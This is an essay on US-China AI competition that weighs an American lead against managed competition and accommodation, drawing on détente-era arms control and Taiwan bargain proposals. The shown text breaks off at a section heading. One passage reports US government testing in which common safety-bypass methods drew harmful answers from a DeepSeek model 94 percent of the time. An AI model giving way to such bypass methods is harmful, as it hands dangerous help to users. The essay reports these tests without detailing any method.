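# Managed competition and accommodation as alternatives to an American AI lead over China

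## The strategy of an American AI lead, and the alternatives to it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American presidents of both parties have tried to keep the United States in front. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced computer chips to China. A minority of American scholars and policy analysts think that seeking a commanding lead is a mistake, or that such a lead is out of reach. They want the United States to accept China as a rough equal in AI, but they disagree about what that would involve.

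Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known cases for a lead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy of its own accord, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" was that the best way to do this was an "entente strategy", a label he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

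The coalition would then combine military superiority (the stick) with a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot), which it would offer to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Rivals would become increasingly isolated and would eventually do better to give up competing and accept the same bargain. If everything went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

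Amodei asked only for a "clear advantage", perhaps a temporary one, which the coalition would have to turn into a lasting settlement. He conceded that this would be very difficult. China has no say in the terms and can only choose, at the end, whether to accept them or face a stronger coalition. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, attacked the plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and reported that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

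### Decisive strategic advantage

Pursuing an American AI lead is expensive and antagonises China, a nuclear power. The strategy's most committed supporters think it is worthwhile because the lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. The term's usual meaning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an advantage "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

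*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind seeking an American lead. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the argument goes, human researchers no longer set the pace, and each generation of systems speeds up the next. Any gap between the leader and the followers then widens, so a country that crosses this threshold slightly ahead becomes impossible to catch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 memo *Situational Awareness* circulated widely in Washington, thought that a lead of months could be decisive. The leader would next use its systems to develop weapons, including drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then shut down other countries' AI programmes by threat or by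 force.

Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and count Amodei among its sources, though he is a cautious one. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because intelligence alone has diminishing returns. In a later essay on export controls, however, he wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable one. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds such a system can control it. Many AI risk advocates (the researchers, campaigners and laboratory staff whose main concern is catastrophe caused by advanced AI) reject that assumption.

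In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a simple game before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In the game, two countries each choose whether to race. If both race, each scores 2, and if neither does, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of these scores matters. Each country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and score 2, when they could each have scored 3 by holding back.

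The 0 in this game stands for life under a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI cannot provide such an advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", since the other countries can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up. If holding back against a racing rival were worth more than 2, racing would no longer be the better reply, and the case for accepting almost any sacrifice to stay ahead would weaken.

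Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation credibly. Analysts fear that AI could do this by locating and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would thwart such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, and that other scholars expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

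According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but has not opened a durable gap in capability. This is evidence against the belief that resources alone secure a lead. It is weaker evidence against the dominance doctrine, because the doctrine's supporters expect a durable gap only once AI systems have taken over AI research.

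American officials have still adopted much of the doctrine's language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Primacy and restraint

The debate over AI continues an older one about American grand strategy. The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by the think tank Defense Priorities, defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how it can best "cause" security for itself. Primacy is the strategy of keeping the United States clearly stronger than any rival. Advocates of restraint want fewer American commitments and less use of force, and do not see a strong rival as a threat in itself. *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (Avey, Markowitz and Reardon, 2018) divides the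 field more finely, into restraint, deep engagement, liberal internationalism and conservative primacy.

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2024), in *Competing Visions of Restraint*, read restrainers' writings, interviewed sixteen of them and found three main routes to the position. Realists think that American forces abroad provoke other states into resisting the United States. Conservatives fear that a large military role overseas harms the American way of life. Progressives object that it perpetuates injustice and applies military tools to problems that need other solutions. Restrainers disagree about China. Realists, for instance, also care about the balance of power, and China's rise can push some of them back towards a strong American presence in East Asia. Someone who favours restraint in Europe or the Middle East may therefore be a hawk on China.

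Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applied restraint to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026). They start from the view that the United States is already unusually safe, with nuclear deterrence as additional protection. On this view, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it grows large enough to undermine American security, and their core question is whether an AI-powered China would threaten the American homeland. Chinese firms might build better models, win customers and make China richer without doing that. Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead in AI, but they would rely mainly on investment at home and less on trade restrictions to hold China back.

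*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that each state tries to preserve its power relative to the others, because no authority stands above states and none can count on help. On that view, a shrinking lead is dangerous even before a rival exploits it. Restrainers answer that the nuclear deterrent makes relative power less important, but supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to defeat the deterrent. Lonergan and Jensen assume that nuclear weapons will keep providing protection and do not work through the possibility that AI might remove it. Their argument is persuasive as long as deterrence holds, but a reader who thinks a superintelligence could break deterrence has little reason to accept the rest.

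### Compute and the export licence

Much of the competition depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data while computers adjust its billions of internal settings, or weights. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it takes more compute as more people use the model. Developers do both mostly on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design. Chips are the bottom layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. The higher layers are the data centres that house the chips, the cloud services that rent them out, the models, and the applications.

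Advanced chips are scarce because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make the best of them, and the supply chain also depends on specialised firms in South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. Lonergan and Jensen judge that the United States could not easily bring this expertise home. China could not easily copy it either. In *The AI Export Dilemma* (December 2024), Winter-Levy wrote that too few of the advanced chips made in Chinese factories worked and that the factories could not meet the country's own demand, though he warned that this might not last. China also has leverage, because chipmakers and other manufacturers need gallium and rare earths. Lonergan and Jensen put its share of the world's gallium supply at 98 percent and its share of rare earth processing at 90 percent.

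Compute is easier to control than ideas or data because it consists of physical goods from a handful of suppliers. The US government controls it mainly through export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules on which products need a licence for which destinations, using performance thresholds for AI chips. A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold to a Chinese customer must apply to BIS, which can refuse the sale or approve it with or without conditions. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan. A licence requirement can therefore work as a near-total ban or a light check, depending on how BIS decides on applications, and an administration can change course without a new law.

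Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to steer or limit AI development. The technology analyst Triolo (2025), in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the idea to AI safety researchers who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. By his account, its focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Triolo opposes the result, but his history helps explain why many people who fear AI catastrophe came to support chip controls against China, even though they also want its cooperation.

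Winter-Levy found a similar mix of motives when he interviewed companies, academics and officials about exports to other countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of tight control tended to expect dramatic advances in AI soon. Supporters of wide sales included many American businesses, as well as analysts who expected slower progress. A third group wanted to trade access to American technology for political or technical concessions.

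### Five programmes

Critics of the bid for a decisive lead have put forward five main programmes.

- Under managed strategic competition, the United States and China go on competing in AI within agreed limits, red lines and channels of communication.
- Mutual guardrails are specific limits or procedures that both governments accept to keep rivalry from becoming disaster, such as a rule that a human being must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
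- With tacit spheres of technological influence, each power quietly tolerates that some countries rely mainly on the other's AI stack.
- Those who accept rough parity want Washington to settle for a state in which neither country's AI lead is large enough to threaten the other's security.
- Looser chip controls would let American companies sell Chinese customers more chips, or better ones.

Managed strategic competition and accommodation both involve dealing with Beijing, so they are easy to confuse. A government that manages competition still tries to stay ahead. It wants rules that keep the contest from ending in war or accident, and it can tighten chip controls while its diplomats talk, as the Biden administration did. Accommodation means conceding something valuable that a rival wants, in order to reduce the risk of conflict. The concession may be small or part of a trade. An emergency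 telephone line between the two militaries would not count, because neither side gives up an advantage, but it would be accommodation if Washington tried to calm relations by licensing a chip that Chinese firms cannot make for themselves.

Guardrails fit either approach, since both sides accept the same limit. Spheres and parity lean towards accommodation, because Washington stops contesting certain markets under spheres and gives up its ambition to lead under parity. Chip sales are harder to place, because people support them for opposite reasons. Triolo lists lighter controls on inference hardware among the measures that could build confidence between the two governments, which makes them a concession with a diplomatic purpose. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Winter-Levy quotes, wants American open-source models to spread freely in order "to drive American and Western AI to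 absolute global dominance". Someone who applies that reasoning to chips may favour selling them to China as a way to pursue primacy, by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

Supporters of one programme often reject another. Lonergan and Jensen want lighter regulation of American AI firms so that they can grow. Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but one of their main reasons is that racing weakens safety rules, and they want the United States to do more for AI safety, both alone and with other countries. The disagreement over chips is sharper. Winter-Levy reports one safety argument for tight controls, which is that every new country with large computing clusters may become another competitor and leave all of them less room for testing. Triolo argues that the controls have blocked progress on safety, because guardrails cannot win global acceptance without the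 Chinese government and Chinese companies.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose that Washington make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. They propose this instead of trying to win the race to advanced AI or restrict its pace.

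## 1969–1979: what détente limited, and why it broke down

American and Soviet leaders tried versions of most of these programmes during détente, the relaxation of tension between their countries from roughly 1969 to 1979. They accepted parity in long-range nuclear weapons and agreed on rules for dangerous encounters at sea. American companies sold the Soviet Union industrial equipment. But both governments kept modernising their arsenals and backing opposite sides in foreign wars. Détente ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, though some of its agreements lasted for decades.

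### Ceilings on missiles and missile defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two resulting agreements in Moscow.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. Each government feared that a rival with good defences could strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in return, and each would have built more missiles to overwhelm such defences. Keeping both countries vulnerable removed that reason for building. The preamble, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), describes limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around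 a missile field, with up to 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and barred both countries from passing their systems to others.

The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, for five years. Neither country could start new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and each could add submarine launchers up to its ceiling only by dismantling older launchers. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the freeze as a holding action while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement.

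These limits left the Soviet Union with more launchers. Nixon could accept that because the agreement did not cover bombers, where the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile. American missiles had begun to carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile hit several targets, and the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington, still objected to the unequal numbers. In September 1972 Congress adopted his amendment asking for equal levels in any later treaty.

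President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal levels of strategic arms at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to Ford's memoir, quoted by the Ford Library, the alternative was to give the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more missiles with MIRVs. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for equal numbers but doubted that Moscow would agree. The joint statement, held by the Ford Library (1974), contains the phrase "equality and equal security" but no figures. Ford announced the figures a week later at a news conference, which was printed in the State Department's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974).

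| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers frozen in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, 1972 ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, 1972 ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence launchers, from 1974 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-range missiles and heavy bombers, Vladivostok | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, Vladivostok | 1,320 | 1,320 |

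The Vladivostok agreement is the clearest case of two rivals agreeing to parity, and critics attacked it at once. One objection was that Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could carry more warheads. Ford told reporters that the United States was free to build bigger missiles too. The country had not yet reached the agreed limit, and he said it had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". He put the yearly cost of strategic arms at around $18 billion, but argued that both countries would have built far more without the agreement.

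The bargaining at Vladivostok suggests that some of these numbers mattered more politically than militarily. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the American side telling Brezhnev that it made no strategic difference whether he put MIRVs on 200 heavy missiles or 300, but that a lower limit would help politically in the United States. Negotiators took until June 1979 to turn the framework into a treaty, SALT II, largely because they disagreed over how to treat new American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

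### Counting from space

In 1972 neither government would let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases. Both agreements relied instead on "national technical means", a country's own instruments for watching another from a distance, such as reconnaissance satellites (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Each government promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide weapons from them.

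Satellites could count missile launchers because a silo takes months to build and stays in one place, and a submarine takes years to build in a shipyard. They could not see how many warheads sat inside a missile, so the negotiators limited launchers.

American negotiators wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because their numbers would be hard to verify. The Soviet side refused, and the Americans settled for a unilateral statement that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the Americans issued their own definition. When the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, American critics called this cheating, although Moscow had never accepted the definition.

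A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with complaints of violations in private but could not punish anyone. In December 1974 Ford said that he knew of no Soviet violations but that there were "some ambiguities", which he would take to the commission.

### Rules for ships and principles for everything else

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other at close range. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the heads of the two navies' delegations signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set out how captains and pilots should behave:

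- Ships shadowing another vessel had to keep far enough away to avoid endangering it, and they could not obstruct a formation's manoeuvres.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
- Pilots had to approach ships with caution and could not perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships used agreed signals to announce their intentions, and each government gave several days' notice of dangerous activity on the high seas.

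Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. It also set no minimum distance between ships, so captains kept some discretion. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement had less effect where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had a right to sail through its territorial waters there.

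Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Basic Principles of Relations on 29 May 1972, in which both governments promised restraint and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims. The document did not define unilateral advantage or provide a way to settle disputes about it. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet weapons. When Moscow threatened to send troops to enforce a ceasefire, Washington put its forces on a higher state of alert. Each government could accuse the other of breaking the principles but could not prove it.

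### Technology trade and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

Since 1949 the United States and its allies had coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. This informal body in Paris kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed product to a communist country needed the consent of all the others. During détente the members granted many exceptions, and the United States came to request them most often.

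The best-known sale of the period was to the Kama River truck plant, a huge complex east of Moscow. From 1971 the Nixon administration licensed American companies to supply its foundry and other equipment, and the US Export-Import Bank helped finance the purchases. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow a stake in good behaviour. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials reported that Soviet forces were using trucks from the plant. The Carter administration stopped further shipments, but the factory was already running.

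Congress had undone the larger trade bargain by then. In October 1972 the two governments had signed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would settle its wartime debts and the United States would apply its normal tariffs to Soviet goods. Moscow had recently imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries restricting emigration. Congress also capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million.

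Kissinger thought he had a compromise in October 1974, based on private Soviet assurances. Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 emigrants a year. Moscow denied having promised any number, and in January 1975 it cancelled the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Supporters of Jackson's amendment point out that emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, but by then Moscow also wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the law caused.

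The episode weakened the negotiating position of any American president. Nixon and Kissinger had offered something that only Congress could deliver, so Soviet leaders had less reason afterwards to make concessions in return for such offers.

### The bioweapons violation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention had no inspection system. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

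The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

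Satellites helped little because a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A ban on an AI capability could be similarly hard to verify, because developers could do the forbidden work inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

### Why détente collapsed

Critics in the 1970s, including Jackson and the historian Richard Pipes, blamed Soviet conduct. They argued that Moscow used détente to gain Western technology while it built up its forces and expanded abroad. They pointed to Soviet support for Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and then to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

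In his memoirs, Kissinger placed much of the blame on Washington. His policy depended on rewarding Soviet restraint and punishing its absence. The Jackson–Vanik amendment took away the rewards, and Congress's refusal to fund American allies in Angola took away a punishment. Watergate had also weakened the presidency.

Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who took part in the SALT negotiations, argued in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that the two governments never meant the same thing by détente. Soviet leaders believed that nuclear parity entitled them to act around the world as the United States did. Americans expected parity to come with Soviet restraint, even as they worked to push Soviet influence out of Egypt.

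Garthoff's explanation best fits the vagueness of the Basic Principles. It is also compatible with much of the evidence for the other two explanations, since a government that felt entitled to intervene abroad would do so, and Congress would react. Each account gives advocates of managed strategic competition a different problem. If Pipes was right, a rival will exploit agreements whatever they contain, whereas Kissinger's explanation implies that a president with more support might have succeeded.

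Under détente, precise obligations that each side could check for itself held up better than general promises of restraint. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II, which never took legal effect, yet both governments largely observed its limits until 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

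### How well the analogy fits AI

Of the limits agreed during détente, numerical ceilings apply least well to AI. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it somewhere else. An analyst can identify a data centre from a satellite photograph but cannot tell which models are inside.

Chips are closer to silos because they are physical objects, and some AI risk advocates hope to base verification on them. But developers can use chips they do not own. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that a Chinese company could lawfully train a model entirely on American cloud services. He also described distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one and so needs less compute. A cap on chips in Chinese data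 centres would miss both methods. However, a cloud company can cut off a customer if it knows who the customer is, an advantage Washington lacked at Kama River.

Chips also differ in quality, as missiles did. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times as good within two years. Equal numbers of chips would therefore mean very unequal computing power. Negotiators could cap total computing power instead, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year.

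The deeper difference is that nobody has identified a point in AI beyond which a further lead stops mattering. By 1974 nuclear parity had brought the superpowers to such a point, since each could destroy the other and another hundred missiles changed little. Lonergan and Jensen would point to nuclear deterrence, but deterrence makes a further AI lead unimportant only if AI cannot defeat it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is another model. It mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, which agreed not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear power. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, suggested that Washington and Beijing could likewise supply AI to any country that agreed not to release dangerous open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. McGuire shared his concern about such models but pointed out that China joined the nuclear treaty only in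 1992. He also said Chinese officials believe the United States used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Mallaby had just visited China and found its experts more open to discussing AI governance than this implies. Both men were reporting impressions, which are not strong evidence of what Beijing would sign.

Incident procedures transfer better to AI. The naval rules worked without a count of either side's ships and did not depend on parity. A government can warn another about an AI accident without revealing how many chips it has, and Washington announced a channel with Beijing for such incidents in September 2026. However, a warship flies a flag and has a captain who answers for it, whereas an AI system that causes damage abroad may belong to a private company, and its victims may not know where it came from.

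Safety exchanges have the most direct precedent. In the 1960s American officials told their Soviet counterparts about permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters a code. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to steal or fire without authority. Even McGuire, who opposes selling advanced chips to China, cited this as cooperation worth repeating.

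The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States has shared such technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. He argues that it depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a complicated safety system requires specialists from both countries to work together, which risks exposing weapon designs, so they need to have built up trust beforehand. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly finds that earlier contact helped cooperation with the Soviet Union, while the lack of it held back cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

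That is an argument for starting technical talks on AI before anyone urgently needs them. Contacts on nuclear security show how easily such talks lapse. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

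RAND also warns that many AI safety technologies are dual use. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, would also make the model more useful to an army. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests weighing how much safety each technique adds against how much capability it adds. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Washington would probably want its adversaries to adopt it. But nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, so officials would have to rely on experts' judgement.

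*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Knight and Singer (2026), proposes a more practical line, under which the two countries would share how to run safety tests but keep the contents secret. For instance, experts could discuss how to set up a laboratory study that uses harmless substitutes to measure whether AI helps novices make dangerous compounds, without revealing the prompts that get a model to help or the biological knowledge involved. They could also discuss safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, but anything that requires access to a model's inner workings would stay off limits.

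The two countries would bring unequal knowledge to such an exchange. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common methods for bypassing safety controls drew harmful answers from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. They say China needs to invest in its own testing to make cooperation worthwhile. The gap also gives the United States a reason to share what it knows, because it would benefit from safer Chinese models just as it benefited from safer Soviet weapons.

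The two countries agree to some extent on what to discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Written concern is weak evidence of future conduct, since the Soviet Union signed the bioweapons convention and then violated it. But exchanging testing methods does not depend on compliance as a ban does. If Beijing never used the methods it received, the United States would be no worse off, provided the methods did not help China improve its models.

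## 2012–2022: accommodation and managed competition before AI moved to the centre

Most proposals for living with China as an equal in AI reuse ideas that scholars and officials developed between 2012 and 2022 about the future of American power in East Asia. Hugh White, Charles Glaser and Lyle Goldstein wanted Washington to concede something substantial to Beijing, while Kurt Campbell, Jake Sullivan and Kevin Rudd wanted the two countries to keep competing within limits.

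### White: sharing power in Asia

White, an Australian professor of strategic studies, published *The China Choice* in 2012. He argued that American leadership in Asia had rested on Chinese consent. When Nixon visited in 1972, China's economy was less than a twentieth the size of America's, so Beijing accepted an unequal relationship for the time being. White pointed out in *Extract from 'The China choice'* that forty years later China was already richer relative to the United States than the Soviet Union had ever been.

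Hugh White thought Washington could resist China, withdraw from Asia, or stay there while allowing China a larger role. Most Americans assumed that resistance was the only choice. White preferred to share power because he expected each country to be strong enough to stop the other from leading Asia, so that any bid for dominance would bring a long rivalry neither could win.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, who criticised the plan in 2015, quotes its main rules. The great powers of Asia would form a concert. Its members would not seek primacy, would accept each other's political systems as legitimate, and would oppose any state that tried to dominate another member. Each could arm itself, but "forces strong enough to threaten the independence of other great powers are not acceptable". Applied to AI, that rule would allow the United States and China to have strong AI industries but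 forbid either from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Washington would have to treat China as a peer, and Beijing would have to give up hope of leading Asia, even as the world's richest power.

The Diplomat's *Why a U.S.-China 'Grand Bargain' in Asia Would Fail* (2012) objected that the concert would concede a sphere of influence to Beijing. Glaser thought White had focused on the wrong danger, since war was more likely to start from a small dispute or over Taiwan than from an open attempt to dominate the region.

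### Glaser: a trade over Taiwan

In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

He drew on bargaining theory, which holds that war becomes more likely as the gap widens between what a country has and what its power could win. A concession narrows that gap. It could also ease the arms competition, because China wanted to control the sea lanes that carry its oil largely for fear of an American blockade during a war over Taiwan, and the United States wanted to control the same water.

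Whether the plan would work depends on what China wants. The concession would satisfy China if its aims stop at Taiwan, but if it wants to push the United States out of Asia, it would learn that Washington gives way under pressure. Glaser meant China's half of the bargain to test which was true. The disputed islands are tiny, with the Senkaku/Diaoyu group covering about seven square kilometres and the Spratly features about five. If Beijing refused to compromise over them in exchange for Taiwan, it would reveal larger ambitions, and Washington would then keep its commitment to Taiwan.

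China could also sign the bargain and break it once it had grown stronger. Glaser replied that China would have a reason to do so only if its aims went beyond the terms. He wanted more American forces committed to Japan so that a broken bargain would do little harm. He also suggested a phased version, in which Washington stopped arms sales to Taiwan while Beijing stopped using force to advance its maritime claims, and either side could reverse its step. He admitted that the choice between his plan and existing policy was not clear-cut, and that Congress would have to repeal the Taiwan Relations Act. *Grand Bargain or Bad Idea?* (Easley, Kim and Glaser, 2016) continued the argument in the same journal.

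Glaser measured Taiwan's strategic value mainly in submarines and sea lanes, and found it modest. Factories on the island now make the best AI chips, so ending the American commitment to defend Taiwan, as he proposed, could give Beijing influence over the main source of American compute. Applying his reasoning today requires including that risk.

### Goldstein: cooperation in small steps

Goldstein (2015), who taught at the U.S. Naval War College, distrusted sudden grand bargains. In *Is It Time to Meet China Halfway?* he proposed "cooperation spirals", the reverse of an escalation spiral. One government makes a small concession, the other answers with a comparable one, and the trust this builds makes larger concessions possible. He drew up ten spirals, on subjects from climate change to Korea, each with five steps per country.

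The idea draws on work by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that reciprocity can produce cooperation even between selfish players. Their best-known example is "tit for tat", in which a player copies the other's last move. Goldstein added that the steps should be gradual, fair and enforceable.

In Just World Educational's *Transcript* (2020), he explains the Taiwan spiral to an interviewer. The table shows the spiral's early rounds and where it leads.

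| Round | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduces its forces on Guam | Holds military exchanges with Taiwan without preconditions |
| 2 | Closes the military office of the American Institute in Taiwan, its unofficial embassy | Moves missiles back from the coast |
| 3 | Stops selling Taiwan new types of weapon | Supports a larger international role for Taiwan |
| Later | Gives up its remaining role in Taiwan's defence | Limits its amphibious forces, then negotiates a settlement that rules out force and keeps Chinese troops and party officials off the island |

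Goldstein wanted the United States to move first because it was the stronger power. Each early step is visible and easy to reverse, so neither government risks much by trying it, but the ease of reversal also limits the value of each step. He conceded that China could bring its missiles forward again and was expert at hiding mobile launchers in caves, although satellites could confirm that many had moved.

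Under Goldstein's proposal, Taiwan would eventually govern itself within a Chinese confederation. Its 23 million people would have little say in the early rounds. Goldstein acknowledged that Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong had convinced many of them that promises of self-government were worthless, but he still thought such an offer could last.

Goldstein accepted more openly than White that Beijing would have a sphere of influence in the Asia-Pacific. He compared this with Britain's decision around 1900 to make room for the United States, which turned a rival into a partner. He expected to be accused of appeasement, a charge critics now make against chip sales. He answered that his proposals would anger nationalists in Beijing just as much, because China would have to revise its claims in the East and South China Seas and renounce force against Taiwan.

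This method suits export licences better than it suits Taiwan. Washington can license chips in small batches, wait for China to respond, and stop if it does not. But Washington cannot take back chips already shipped or the models Chinese developers have trained on them.

### Campbell and Sullivan: competition without an end

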